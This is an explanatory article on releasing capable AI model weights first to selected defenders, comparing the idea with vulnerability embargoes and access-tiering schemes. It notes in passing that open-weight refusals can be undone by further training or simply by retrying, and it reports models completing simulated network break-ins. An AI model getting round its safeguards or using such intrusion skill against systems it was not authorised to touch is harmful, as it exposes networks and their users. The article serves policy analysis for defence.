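# Early Access for Defenders Before the Open Release of AI Model Weights

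## What defender-first release is

Defender-first release is a proposal for publishing the weights of a capable AI model in two stages. The developer first gives the model to selected people who protect software, networks or public health, then releases it to everyone else after a fixed period. The idea comes from computer security, where a person who finds a flaw in a program usually tells its makers privately and publishes it later, often after 90 days. Supporters propose defender-first release for models that can help attackers as well as defenders, and so far they have mostly discussed cyberattacks.

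### Weights, and what publishing them gives up

A modern AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, which encode what the model can do. Anyone who has the file, a program to run it and enough computing power can use the model.

Developers hand out models in two ways. Under hosted access the weights stay on the servers of the developer or a cloud company, and users send requests over the internet and get answers back. ChatGPT works like this. The provider can monitor the traffic, refuse a request, close an account or withdraw the model altogether. With open weights the developer posts the file itself, and anyone can download it, run it and modify it. *Mitigating Cyber Risk in the Age of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) lists Meta's Llama series and the models of Mistral and DeepSeek as examples. (Open-source AI, in the strict sense, also requires the training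 data and code. Most open-weight models don't meet that standard.)

Publishing weights is irreversible. A developer can take down its download page but cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded, even if someone discovers a dangerous use a month later.

Publishing the weights also lets users remove safeguards. Some of a hosted model's safeguards are outside the model, such as filters that screen requests, monitoring, and limits on who may use it. These depend on controlling access, as The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* points out, so they can't reliably carry over to open weights. Someone who runs the model on their own computer can leave out the filter, for example. Other safeguards are in the weights, chiefly the training that makes a model refuse harmful requests, and a user can undo that with some further training. Sometimes even that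 isn't necessary. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, gave DeepSeek V4-Pro reverse-engineering tasks, the model sometimes refused, but retrying got past the refusal. Users get around hosted safeguards too, but the provider can fix the weakness afterwards.

### Flaws, exploits and patches

A vulnerability is a mistake in software that lets someone make the software do things its makers never intended. For example, the code that opens photographs on a phone reads a picture's width and height from the start of the file, sets aside enough memory for a picture of that size, and copies the picture in. If the programmer forgot to check that the picture matches its stated size, an attacker can build a file that states a small size but contains far more data. The extra data spills into neighbouring memory, and with enough care the attacker can get the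 phone to run it as a program.

The missing check is the vulnerability, and the doctored picture is an exploit, a working way to take advantage of it. The vulnerability is a zero-day as long as the people who maintain the photo code don't know about it, because they have had zero days to fix it. The patch is the corrected code, perhaps with just one line added.

That line may take minutes to write, but each phone stays open to attack until someone has tested the patch, the phone maker has shipped it and the owner has installed it. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026), a game-theoretic study of model release, starts from the fact that defenders have more steps to complete than attackers. An attacker finds a flaw, writes an exploit and strikes, while a defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it, ship it and then wait for users to install it. Shipping the patch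 also gives attackers another way to find the flaw, because comparing the old code with the new often shows where it was. Defence therefore depends on installed protection, meaning a fix that is working where the harm would occur.

An AI model that is good at spotting missing checks is useful to both the maintainer and the attacker, so this capability is called dual-use. O'Shei (2026) writes in *Gating GPT-6 Cyber buys time but shifts the risk* that finding a flaw takes exactly the same reasoning as exploiting it. That seems too strong, because noticing the missing check in the photo code is much easier than arranging the surplus data, but the overlap is large. Landolt and colleagues report that Mozilla used Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview to find and fix 271 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser. The same model was the first to complete AISI's simulated break-in of a company network.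 Access to the model was hosted in both cases.

### The sequence

The proposal has five steps:

1. The developer tests the finished model to learn what it would add to an attacker's abilities.
2. The developer chooses the selected defenders.
3. It gives them access. This opens the defender window, the period in which they can use the model and the public cannot.
4. The defenders find weaknesses, fix them and get the fixes installed.
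5. The developer publishes the weights.

In a hypothetical example, a developer finishes training a model called Heron on 11 January 2027 and tests it until 5 February. The tests show that Heron can find serious flaws in widely used code and write exploits for many of them. By 26 February the developer has selected sixty defenders, including the phone makers and the volunteers who maintain the photo code. Hosted access opens on 1 March, and the developer announces that the weights will follow on 1 July.

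On 9 March the volunteers, using Heron, find the missing check. They have a patch by 12 March and finish testing it on 26 March, and the phone makers start sending it out in April. By 1 July four phones in five are running the corrected code. Heron's weights are released that day, and anyone who downloads them can use the model to find the old mistake in an afternoon. The exploit still works on the remaining phones, whose owners have put off the update or whose makers no longer supply updates.

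Landolt and colleagues argue that the developer should delay the open release because, if both sides get the same model on the same day, attackers still have fewer tasks to complete than defenders. A period in which only defenders have the new model, while attackers are a generation behind, gives defenders time to work through their longer list. In their game, this early release was the best option for both defenders and the developer. The game's capability figures came from a panel of language models standing in for human forecasters, so the result shows that the argument is internally consistent but doesn't measure how much early access would help.

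Publishing Heron's weights at all, instead of keeping the model hosted for good, needs a separate justification. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) argues that restriction delays only those who have no other route to the capability. A state agency or a rich criminal group may be able to steal weights, train a copy on a hosted model's answers, buy access through a middleman or use a comparable foreign release. A volunteer maintainer usually can't. If attackers find a substitute (another model or route adequate for the same task) sooner than ordinary defenders do, permanent restriction delays defenders more than attackers. Open weights also offer privacy and competition, and let people inspect and adapt a model locally.

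Commey doesn't conclude from this that developers should publish. Small-time attackers have hardly any substitutes, so they gain nearly the whole capability on the day of release, and nobody can recall the copies. The paper compares four policies: lasting controlled access, a defender window followed by publication, immediate open weights with default safeguards, and immediate open weights with minimal restrictions. Each policy comes out best under some set of assumptions, and how often it does depends heavily on the ranges Commey allows for the inputs.

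Thinking Machines' *A Safe Path to Open Weights*, an AI company's statement of its own position, rejects indiscriminate release and says that safety depends on both the model and the ecosystem around it. A defender window is one way to improve the ecosystem. It doesn't change Heron itself, which is as dangerous on 1 July as it was on 1 March.

### Why the question became pressing in 2026

Defender-first release matters little unless models can really help attackers break into networks, and AISI's tests in 2026 strongly suggest that they can. AISI's range "The Last Ones", a simulated network for practising attacks, involves a 32-step corporate break-in, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimated that this would take humans 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete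 all 32 steps, which it did in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 soon followed, with 2 successes in 10 attempts, according to Axios' *OpenAI makes its Mythos rival more widely available to cyber defenders*. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* later reported 3 in 10 for GPT-5.5 and 6 in 10 for a newer version of Mythos Preview. With ten attempts each, the difference between 2 and 3 is meaningless, and even the difference between 3 and 6 could be luck. But the newer Mythos Preview also solved "Cooling Tower", an industrial equipment range that no model had completed before, in 3 of 10 attempts.

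These were easy targets in some respects. The networks were small, nobody was defending them, the models started with a foothold inside, and they faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI therefore declined to say whether Mythos Preview could attack a well-defended system.

AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, the work took five months, and AISI predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. On 1 December, AISI announced that GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6 Astra had solved it. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to completion, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every attempt, according to Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity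 simulation*. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run took 15.4 hours and cost $168, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

This result also has substantial caveats. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards, no human security team was responding, one of Windows' own protections was off, and a router error let the models reach internal systems without having to break in first. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) warned against reading the result as proof that AI can reliably compromise any hardened organization. But he thought it possible, "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some British company networks on their own.

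Every model in these tests was hosted, but the results matter for open weights because open models catch up after a lag. Haigh, quoted in Help Net Security, puts that lag at 4 to 6 months, based on AISI's reporting, and expects open models comparable to Astra during 2027. AISI measured a lag of 6 to 10 months in 2025. It also cautioned that the narrower gap doesn't predict whether open models will repeat the jumps that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made. If Haigh is right, though, some developer will have weights with these skills within about a year and will have to decide what to do with them.

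### Hosted programs and the missing last step

Developers have already given defenders early or special access to strong models, which some writers call differential access. The known programs led to hosted release or no release, whereas defender-first release ends in open weights. Anthropic shared Mythos Preview with selected organizations through Project Glasswing but, according to *The Deferral Trap*, did not intend to release the model to the public.

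OpenAI came closer to the full sequence in November 2026. It restricted GPT-6 Cyber to vetted defenders. About two weeks later, it put models with comparable cyber capabilities on general sale, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Unlocks Cyber Power as Google Slashes AI Costs* reported. The public versions carry guardrails against cyberattacks, so PYMNTS went a little far in concluding that banks must now assume attackers have the same tools as their own defenders. OpenAI sells the models through paid plans and an API (a connection that lets customers' programs send requests to its servers), so it can still tighten those guardrails or cut off a customer, neither of which it could do after publishing the weights.

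As of December 2026, there appears to be no public case of a defender window that ended in open weights. Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 and OpenAI's GPT-2 both had a delay before their full release, but neither delay was reserved for defenders. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American evaluation by UK AISI and CAISI, gives 16 July as Kimi K3's release date and 27 July as the latest date planned for its weights, a gap of up to eleven days. Kimi K3 also performed significantly below the strongest models of the time. OpenAI published GPT-2's weights in 2019 after a staged release based on model size, which The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos* describes as a rollout of increasingly large versions.

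The hosted programs are still useful evidence of how fast a maintainer can find and repair flaws with a strong model, because that shouldn't depend much on what the developer does with the model afterwards. They are far less useful for predicting what happens when the early-access window closes. If defenders are behind schedule, the provider of a hosted model can keep the restrictions on for another month, or bring them back if problems follow. Heron's developer can postpone the 1 July release, but can't undo it once the weights are public.

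### What decides whether a window is worth having

Commey writes the basic requirement as an inequality:

$$T_P < \min\{T_S, \tau\}$$

Here $T_P$ is the time selected defenders need to deploy protection, $T_S$ is the time capable attackers need to obtain an adequate substitute, and $\tau$ is the length of the window, all counted from the day access opens. The defenders have to deploy protection before the attackers obtain a substitute and before the weights are released.

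For Heron, $\tau$ is 122 days. Suppose another company publishes a model just as good at finding flaws on 20 April, day 50. A phone that received the patch on day 40 got it in time, but one that received it on day 70 was too late, even though Heron's public release was still seven weeks away. The developer chooses $\tau$ but doesn't control when a phone gets the patch or when a substitute appears, and a longer window doesn't help a phone once the substitute is out. Whether a rival model counts as a substitute depends on the task, since one that finds flaws as well as Heron does may be useless for running a whole intrusion.

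So a window's worth depends on how fast defenders install protection, how fast attackers find substitutes, and how likely a leak is. A leak means that people outside the group get the weights, access to the model or the defenders' findings. Commey's condition leaves out leaks from the selected defenders. A leak of Heron's weights on day 20 would end the head start as surely as a rival release, and a leaked list of unpatched flaws might be worse, since it would save attackers the trouble of searching. Admitting more defenders can speed up protection, but it also raises the risk of a leak. Admitting six hundred organizations instead of sixty would probably get more phones patched by July, but there would be ten times as many places where the model or its findings could leak.

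## The precedent of vulnerability embargoes

People in software security have long faced a smaller version of the same choice, about a single flaw rather than a model. In coordinated disclosure, whoever finds the flaw reports it privately to those who can fix it, with a date for making it public. If several organizations need time to prepare, they may agree to an embargo and keep the flaw secret until that date. Defender-first release borrows from both practices, which have written rules and a history of leaks.

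### From private report to installed fix

Suppose a researcher finds the missing check in the photo code by hand, years before Heron exists. She writes privately to the maintainers to explain the flaw, perhaps attaching an exploit as proof. They confirm the flaw, then write, test and release a patch. She publishes the details some time after the patch, or when a deadline runs out. Phone owners install the patch over the following weeks, and some never do.

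The deadline exists because the maintainers may have other priorities. Project Zero, a Google team that hunts for flaws in widely used software, puts a notice in each private report that begins, "This bug is subject to a 90 day disclosure deadline" (Google Project Zero, 2019). If the vendor (the company or project responsible for the software) has no patch by day 90, the team discloses the flaw anyway.

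Google Project Zero's *90+30 policy* gives a vendor that patches a flaw within 90 days another 30 days before the details are published, so a patch on day 47 leads to publication on day 77. A vendor that has nearly finished on day 90 can ask for up to 14 more days, and the details are then published on day 120. If attackers are already using the flaw, the deadline for a patch drops to 7 days, with a possible 3 more. Secrecy does little good at that point, because the people who still don't know about the flaw are mostly the victims.

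Project Zero added the 30 days in 2021. Its 2020 rules released the details on day 90 whenever the vendor shipped a patch, so a patch on day 85 left users five days to install it. Willis (2021), announcing the change, explained that the extra period was for users to adopt the patch. Other organizations allow longer after a patch. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), an update on the hosted program for Mythos Preview, describes the industry convention as disclosure after 90 days, or around 45 days after a patch if one arrives sooner, and Anthropic follows it.

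Even the existence of a vulnerability report used to stay secret until the embargo ended. Willis (2025) announced a trial in July 2025 in which Project Zero publishes the vendor, the product, the report date and the deadline within about a week of reporting, but keeps the technical details private. A developer who announces a defender window reveals roughly as much by disclosing that a capable model exists and when everyone will be able to download it.

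Linux works on a much shorter schedule. Many separate organizations, called distributors, package this free operating system, and each has to ship fixes to its own users. They share a private mailing list for flaws that aren't public yet. Openwall's *Operating system distribution security contact lists*, which contains the list's rules, limits embargoes to 14 days, with less than 7 preferred. Even a few hours' notice may help in extreme cases. The limit applies whether or not a patch is ready. However, anyone reporting a flaw in the kernel, the core of Linux, must first go to the kernel's own security team and wait for a fix. The 14 days are therefore mainly for packaging and testing an existing fix.

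| Rule | Longest time to a fix | Publication of details after a fix |
|---|---|---|
| Google Project Zero, ordinary flaw | 90 days, plus up to 14 on request | 30 days after the patch; day 120 if the vendor used the extra time |
| Google Project Zero, flaw already in use by attackers | 7 days, plus up to 3 | 30 days after the patch; day 37 if the vendor used the extra time |
| Convention that Anthropic follows | 90 days | About 45 days after the patch |
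| Linux distributors' list | 14 days, preferably under 7 | At the end of the embargo |

In *linux-distros list policy and Linux kernel, again*, Solar Designer (2023), the list's founder, quotes Johannes Segitz of the distributor SUSE, who considered the 14-day rule the list's major problem. Segitz accepted the reason for the rule, which is that keeping information private for any length of time is hard. But he said the rule led people to share the information elsewhere and tell the list only near the end of the embargo. A limit that is too short for the work can therefore move the secret to a channel with other rules without shortening the time it is kept.

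### Why the best deadline is neither zero nor unlimited

*Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure* (Arora, Telang and Xu, 2008) treats the disclosure deadline as an economic problem. A coordinator, such as the Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT), which collects reports of flaws and warns the public, decides how long to wait before publishing a flaw. The coordinator can't write the patch, but its deadline influences when the vendor chooses to ship one. The best deadline in this model is neither very short nor very long, because the vendor needs both time to write the patch and a reason to do it promptly.

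A toy version, with invented numbers and a simpler setup than the paper's model, shows how this comes about. Suppose that shipping a patch on day $p$ costs the vendor $8{,}100/p$ thousand dollars, since rushed work costs more. While the flaw is secret and unpatched, customers together lose 1 thousand dollars a day, because an attacker may have found it independently. Once the flaw is public, they lose 9 thousand dollars a day until the patch ships. The vendor bears only a quarter of customers' total losses, through complaints and lost sales.

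If nobody ever publishes, the vendor chooses $p$ to minimize

$$\frac{8{,}100}{p} + \frac{1}{4}\,p,$$

which gives day 180. The vendor takes so long because three quarters of the cost of waiting falls on other people. If the coordinator publishes at once, the quarter share applies to 9 thousand a day, and the same calculation gives day 60. The vendor hurries, but its customers spend those 60 days exposed to everyone. With a deadline of 90 days the vendor ships on day 90 exactly. Finishing earlier would cost it more in rushed work than it would save, and finishing later would expose it to the higher losses.

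| Publication | Patch ships | Vendor's work | Customers' losses | Total (thousand dollars) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Day 0 | Day 60 | 135 | 540 | 675 |
| Day 90 | Day 90 | 90 | 90 | 180 |
| Only after a patch | Day 180 | 45 | 180 | 225 |

No other deadline gets the total below 180. Most of the benefit comes from the threat of publication, since in the middle row the flaw never becomes public while unpatched.

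The best deadline depends on how quickly attackers find flaws for themselves. If AI tools raised customers' losses during the secret period from 1,000 to 4,000 a day, the best deadline in the toy version would fall from 90 days to 60. A shorter deadline wouldn't help, because this vendor doesn't ship a patch before day 60 even when the flaw is public from the start. Beyond that point, only cheaper and faster patching would help.

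Landolt and colleagues list three conditions for disclosure to protect people: attackers don't yet know about the flaw, the vendor patches it before they find it, and turning the released patch into an exploit takes them long enough for users to update. They think AI weakens all three. They draw partly on *Toward a Theory of Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, a model in which releasing an update also reveals the flaw to the attacker. In that model, disclosure can be the best policy only if the attacker can find unknown flaws with few resources, because otherwise the update reveals a flaw the attacker wouldn't have looked for.

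Landolt and colleagues extend this argument to the case where finding flaws takes almost no time or computing. Attackers then find a flaw whether or not it is disclosed, so the timing of disclosure protects nobody, and only a better model can give defenders a head start. This is the strongest theoretical reason for embargoing the model instead of the flaw. But it probably understates the value of secrecy today, because an attacker who still needs three weeks and a lot of computing to find a particular flaw gives the software's maintainers about three weeks to fix it.

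### When early warning is for sale

Under coordinated disclosure, everyone eventually learns of a flaw for free. By the early 2000s, firms such as iDefense were buying reports from the people who found flaws and passing them to paying subscribers. In *Market for Software Vulnerabilities*, Kannan and Telang (2005) asked whether users are better off with such a firm or with a CERT that neither pays finders nor charges users.

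In Kannan and Telang's model, an honest finder and a hacker race to discover a single vulnerability. If the hacker wins, he attacks everyone, including subscribers. If the finder wins, a firm buys the report and protects its subscribers. The firm can then publish the details with proper safeguards, or leak them so that the hacker can attack everyone who didn't subscribe. Kannan and Telang assume that subscribers can't resell or share what they learn, so their result covers leaks by the firm but not by subscribers.

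The firm gains from leaking because danger to outsiders makes a subscription worth more. Let $x$ be the finder's chance of discovering the flaw during the product's life if nobody else were looking, and $y$ the hacker's. The probability that a subscription averts an attack is

$$x\left(1-\frac{y}{2}\right)\ \text{with a leak}, \qquad \frac{xy}{2}\ \text{without one}.$$

If the finder and the hacker each have a 0.4 chance of finding the flaw, a subscription averts an attack 32% of the time with a leak and 8% without. With a leak, the subscription helps whenever the finder finds the flaw first, but without one it helps only if the hacker would later have found the flaw on his own. The paper's pricing formula implies that the firm's most profitable price leaves two thirds of users without a subscription in either case.

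Kannan and Telang conclude that users almost always lose more with a firm that is free to leak than with a CERT that doesn't pay finders. This can hold even if nobody reports flaws voluntarily, which leaves CERT with nothing to pass on. If leaking is banned, users lose less with the firm than they otherwise would, and less than with CERT as long as voluntary reports are rare. Users do best with a publicly funded CERT that pays finders and warns everyone for free. These results depend on assumptions chosen partly for convenience, such as a monopoly firm and particular formulas for losses and effort. Still, the incentive behind the results is simple enough that it would probably hold under other formulas.

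The same problem could arise in a defender window, even if no one leaks anything. A developer that charges for places in the window can charge more if outsiders have more to fear on release day, and the developer sets that day. This doesn't show that developers would time releases to raise prices, but it is a reason to worry about selling places to the highest bidders, especially when volunteers maintain the software that most needs fixing.

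### Microsoft's partners

The Microsoft Active Protections Program (MAPP) may be the closest existing parallel to a group of selected defenders. Microsoft releases most of its patches on one day each month, and MAPP gives makers of security software details of the flaws beforehand. These partners typically get two weeks' notice, according to a report by The Register quoted in Slashdot's *Microsoft Reportedly Cuts China's Early Access to Bug Disclosures, PoC Exploit Code*. They use the time to prepare protections, such as rules that let antivirus software recognize an attack. These protections often give customers more time to decide how to deploy the patch, as Microsoft's *Proof of concept code available for MS12-020* (2012) explains.

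That statement was a response to a leak. In March 2012 Microsoft patched a flaw in Remote Desktop, the Windows feature for controlling a computer from elsewhere. It had already sent the details to its MAPP partners under a strict non-disclosure agreement. A few days later, on 15 March, Microsoft announced that code for exploiting the flaw was circulating publicly. Softpedia's *Microsoft Blames MAPP Partner for Data Leak Plans Better Control of Information* reports that the code appeared to match what the partners had received.

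The leak had few possible sources. The researcher who found the flaw had given his work to the Zero Day Initiative, a program that buys such reports, but the program quickly denied leaking the code. According to SecurityWeek, the public code contained markers that Microsoft's security team used. On 3 May, seven weeks after the announcement, *MAPP update taking action to decrease risk of information disclosure* (Wee, 2012) named the Chinese firm Hangzhou DPTech Technologies as the partner that had broken the agreement. Microsoft removed the firm from the program and tightened its controls.

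Customers who had installed the patch were safe from the leaked code. The rest had less time to install it, because attackers no longer had to work out an exploit for themselves. Expelling the partner protected future reports but could not undo this leak.

In July 2025 attackers exploited flaws in SharePoint, Microsoft's document-sharing software, on a large scale, and Microsoft investigated whether a leak from MAPP had helped them. Bloomberg Tax's *Microsoft Curbs Early Warnings to China Firms About Flaws* (2025) quotes a Microsoft spokesperson, David Cuddy, as saying that the company limited early access that month for participants in countries "where they're required to report vulnerabilities to their governments", which include China. Those participants now get a general written description of a flaw instead of working exploit code, according to Paganini's *After SharePoint attacks, Microsoft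 stops sharing PoC exploit code with China* (2025). Paganini describes the link between the attacks and a leak as something people believed, and it remains a suspicion.

The restriction is informative even if the suspicion is wrong. A firm can sign a non-disclosure agreement in good faith and still have a legal duty to report the flaw to its government, so vetting the firm's honesty doesn't prevent disclosure. Microsoft dealt with this by sending less information. A model's developer can do something similar under hosted access by giving some defenders a more restricted version, but a general written description of the weights would not help defenders find flaws.

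### Spectre and Meltdown

Spectre and Meltdown were flaws in processors, so chip makers, operating system developers and cloud companies had to work together on repairs. A modern processor saves time by guessing which instructions will come next and carrying them out in advance. If the guess is wrong, it discards the results, but the discarded work leaves traces that a malicious program can use to read data it should not have access to.

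By the usual account, researchers told Intel, AMD and Arm about the Meltdown and Spectre processor flaws in June 2017. The group that knew grew to include the largest operating system makers and cloud companies, but it left out many smaller cloud providers, the OpenBSD operating system and the US government's computer emergency team. The participants planned to publish on 9 January 2018, but they published on 3 January after outsiders noticed unusual changes to Linux's public code and the press began to work out what the changes were for.

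This embargo lasted about seven months and ended six days early, so a fairly large group can keep an important secret for a long time. It failed because Linux developers write their code in public, where a large, hurried change to the kernel was hard to disguise. Openwall's rules for the distributors' list treat a flaw as already public once a fix is in a public repository, with occasional exceptions for fixes that don't look like security work. The organizations that hadn't been told in advance fared worst because they had no time to prepare.

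The distributors' list played almost no part in cases like this. Solar Designer recognized that its 14-day limit might be too short for many of the processor flaws that the industry had been handling since mid-2017. He was glad that reporters brought almost none of them to the list, and never more than 14 days before planned disclosure. "We had a lot of luck there," he added. Large companies therefore arranged the embargoes for the flaws that were hardest to fix among themselves, without the list's published limit.

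### Testing the analogy

A patch removes the flaw it was written for, so once every phone has the corrected photo code, nobody has a reason to keep the missing check secret. But Heron keeps finding flaws for as long as anyone runs it. Under hosted access, Anthropic and about 50 partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws with Mythos Preview in the first weeks of Project Glasswing, and Anthropic intended to keep scanning. A defender window therefore contains thousands of separate disclosures, all with the same deadline.

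Flaws that defenders find late in the window leave very little time for a fix. If defenders use Heron to find a flaw on 20 June 2027, an ordinary 90-day deadline would run until 18 September, but Heron's weights come out on 1 July, 11 days after the flaw is found. To allow the full 90 days for a patch and 30 for installation before the release, defenders would have to find and report the flaw by 3 March, two days after their access began. The developer could ask defenders to search the most important code first, which would help with the worst cases, but they will always find some flaws shortly before the release.

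Embargoes and defender windows also differ in when users install the fix. Under an embargo, users start installing it after the secrecy ends. Openwall bars members of the distributors' list from quietly shipping a fix to customers before then, because even an unexplained change can reveal the flaw. In a defender window, protection has to be installed before the window closes, so the public patch, and the weeks in which attackers can study it, also have to come before 1 July. If the window ended as soon as the patches were ready, as an embargo does, most phones would still be exposed.

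The window is mainly useful for clearing the backlog of flaws in existing code, because it cannot protect code that nobody has written yet. If a programmer adds a new mistake to the photo code in August, attackers can use Heron to look for it, but the programmer can use Heron to check the code before it goes out. Anthropic expects models of this class eventually to make software much safer by catching mistakes before release. A mistake caught at that stage needs no patch on anyone's phone, so attackers mostly lose the advantage of having fewer steps. Checking before release works only if developers do it, and it does nothing for old software without a maintainer.

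For the backlog of flaws, early access to a model may even work better than traditional disclosure. Rescorla, whose work Landolt and colleagues cite, found no clear statistical evidence that finding and disclosing flaws makes software much better. One possible reason is that a program contains so many flaws that researchers rarely find the ones attackers would have found. With Heron, defenders and attackers use the same model, so the flaws it easily finds for defenders in March are likely to be among those it easily finds for attackers in July. The overlap won't be complete, since attackers can modify the weights or run the model for longer.

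Defenders must also protect something different. An embargoed report may be a page of text, and Openwall lets members share it only with colleagues who need it to fix the flaw. Heron is a service that sixty organizations, each with perhaps hundreds of employees, use every day. Hosted access makes the model easier to protect than a report in one respect, since the developer can close an account but can't make someone forget what they have read. The findings lack this protection because each must be kept secret like an embargoed report, and the window produces them faster than any earlier disclosure process had to handle.

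An embargoed report is also useful only against the software it describes. A phone maker that learns of the missing check could attack other phones with the same photo code, but it learns nothing about a bank's payment system. With Heron, the same phone maker could search for flaws in the software of the bank, a rival or a foreign ministry. Members of the distributors' list may use a report only to fix the flaw for their own users or, in rare cases, to protect their own essential systems. Who needs to know depends mostly on who ships the affected software. For a general model, that test excludes few organizations, because almost all of them have software to protect.

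The deadline is also less effective here. In Arora and colleagues' model, it works by putting pressure on a vendor that could go faster but would rather not. Heron's release date puts pressure on no vendor in particular, and many of the people who have to meet it are volunteers already working as fast as they can, so an earlier date wouldn't speed them up. Several maintainers told Anthropic that they were severely short of capacity, and some asked it to report flaws more slowly. A firm release date might still speed up large companies that have the staff but put the work off.

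The practice that carries over best is telling the people who can fix a flaw before the people who can exploit it. A developer can also copy several embargo rules by announcing the closing date in advance, admitting organizations with a record of shipping fixes promptly, and requiring them to report any leak at once, as the distributors' list does. The rule for flaws already under attack needs more care. Project Zero shortens its deadline from 90 days to 7 when attackers are already using a flaw, because secrecy then mainly hurts users. If attackers obtain a substitute for Heron, withholding Heron would likewise hurt the defenders who lack access, but publishing the weights would also equip all the attackers who don't have the substitute. Widening hosted access would be a better response than an earlier release.

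The 90-day period used in vulnerability embargoes doesn't carry over to a defender window. Under an embargo, one vendor has 90 days to fix one flaw, counted from when it receives the report. A defender window starts before anyone has found the flaws, so the same period has to cover finding them, fixing them and getting the fixes onto people's machines.

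## Who gets access first and on what terms

Heron's developer has three weeks, from 5 to 26 February 2027, to choose sixty defenders. A browser maker, a rural hospital and a volunteer who maintains one small program might all ask for a place. They would use the model differently and expose the developer to different risks.

In 2026, developers had to decide who would get access to hosted models first and on what terms, and the US government then asked for a say in those decisions. Differential access means giving defenders earlier or fuller access than other people. The most detailed public design for it dates from 2025, before any of the programs described below.

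### Matching access to the model

The designers first rate the model's cybersecurity skill on a scale borrowed from AISI, which runs from 0 (no skill) to 6 (the skill of a well-resourced state). A practitioner with three to ten years of experience scores 3. A model's overall score is its highest score in any area, so a model that scores 2 at hiding its tracks and 5 at finding flaws is rated 5. The designers use skill as a stand-in for risk because they think the field still lacks good studies of who would attack whom with such a model.

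Developers use the score to choose one of three approaches. For weak models, the designers recommend "promote access", in which the developer makes the model as widely available as it can, perhaps by publishing the weights, and offers defenders discounts or higher usage limits to encourage them to use it.

Stronger models call for a "manage access" approach, which gives verified users more access than the public. In the designers' example, major software makers get a model with almost no restrictions. Smaller security firms and researchers get one that will write a proof of concept (an exploit that demonstrates a flaw) but won't plan an attack on a named target. Everyone else gets a model with the ordinary safeguards.

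"Deny by default" gives access to only a handful of defenders. Its designers reserve it for extreme cases, such as a model that gives petty criminals the abilities of a state, or one that finds flaws too fast for coordinated disclosure to keep up. Even then, they want some defenders to benefit, because a rival state might build or steal an equivalent model while everyone else's defences don't improve.

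Defender-first release fits awkwardly into this scheme. Heron gets strict treatment on 1 March and the treatment meant for weak models on 1 July, even though its score hasn't changed. The designers expect developers to loosen access over time, but only once defenders have fixed the existing flaws or open models elsewhere have caught up. A developer who followed this would treat 1 July as provisional and check in June whether either had happened.

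### Scoring the defenders

The designers score each applicant on criticality and maturity. Criticality is how much depends on the applicant, either because its software or services are widely used or because it keeps something essential running. Maturity is how well the applicant protects itself and how readily it can use an AI tool. Applicants for advanced capabilities should also pass a minimum check: reasonable security, no record of malicious behaviour or major regulatory violations, some means of overseeing how staff use the model, and a history of handling security incidents properly.

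The first to get access are keystone defenders, which are essential and well equipped to use the model, and low-maturity critical actors, which are essential but poorly equipped. Force multipliers, such as independent security researchers, come next. They matter less individually but can use the model quickly to help others.

The criteria can't be scored by formula, so applying them takes judgement. The browser maker is an easy case because hundreds of millions of people run its code, it has a security team, and it can send an update to most users within days. It is a keystone defender and should get direct access with few restrictions.

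The rural hospital is essential to the people around it, but it probably has nobody who could run Heron. It also couldn't fix most of what Heron would find, because other companies wrote the software in its scanners and record systems. The designers reach a similar conclusion about power companies, and advise developers to turn to the equipment makers and security contractors that serve those companies.

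A model that finds software flaws may not address the hospital's worst weakness. The designers looked at five attacks or series of attacks on critical infrastructure and judged that bad settings were the main problem in all five. In three, the attackers didn't exploit a major software flaw. In the 2021 Colonial Pipeline attack, for example, the attackers got in through a remote login that didn't require a second proof of identity. Heron could help a contractor check the hospital's settings, but a much weaker model could do that too.

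The scoring has a gap for lone maintainers. Suppose one maintains a program that unpacks compressed files on two billion devices. Her code is as critical as the browser, but she has no security team, no compliance record and no one to oversee her use of the model. The designers group independent researchers who work on open-source code with the force multipliers, a group that would probably be among the first to lose access if a model's risks rose sharply. Cutting off a freelance flaw hunter early makes sense, but it makes much less sense to cut off a maintainer when no one else can ship the fix.

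Vetting a project's maintainer still matters. In 2024, a backdoor was discovered in XZ Utils, a widely used compression tool. The person who planted it had spent about two years winning the trust of the project's maintainer. An AI developer could reduce the risk by letting a maintainer scan only her own project, or by ending her access once a particular job is done, which the designers suggest as an option. It could also run the scan itself and send her the results with tested patches.

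| Applicant | Criticality | Maturity | Category | Most useful access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser maker | High | High | Keystone defender | Direct, with few restrictions |
| Rural hospital | High locally | Low | Low-maturity critical actor | Through its suppliers and security contractors |
| Lone maintainer of widely used code | High, because of the code | Low as an organization | None fits well | Limited to her project, with help reviewing findings |

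### Four schemes and a 90-day rule

One of four proposed schemes, an accelerator, would give early or expanded access to many start-ups and established security companies that serve the energy sector. The aim is to supply finished products to power companies that couldn't adopt a raw model. Governments would help with test sites and trial programs, since the slow part is turning a model into a product that a grid operator will trust.

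The scheme for security researchers could admit tens of thousands of people. A filter blocks requests for exploits from ordinary users but allows them from researchers who have proved their identity and accepted closer logging. Governments might have to promise developers legal protection, because developers could otherwise fear liability for exploits that researchers misused.

A rapid response force is much smaller. A few keystone defenders use the model together to check their products before release, speed up patching and look for intruders in their own systems. This comes closest to Heron's defender window. Because it also has competitors working together, the designers suggest protection from antitrust claims, written carefully so that it doesn't favour the firms already in the group.

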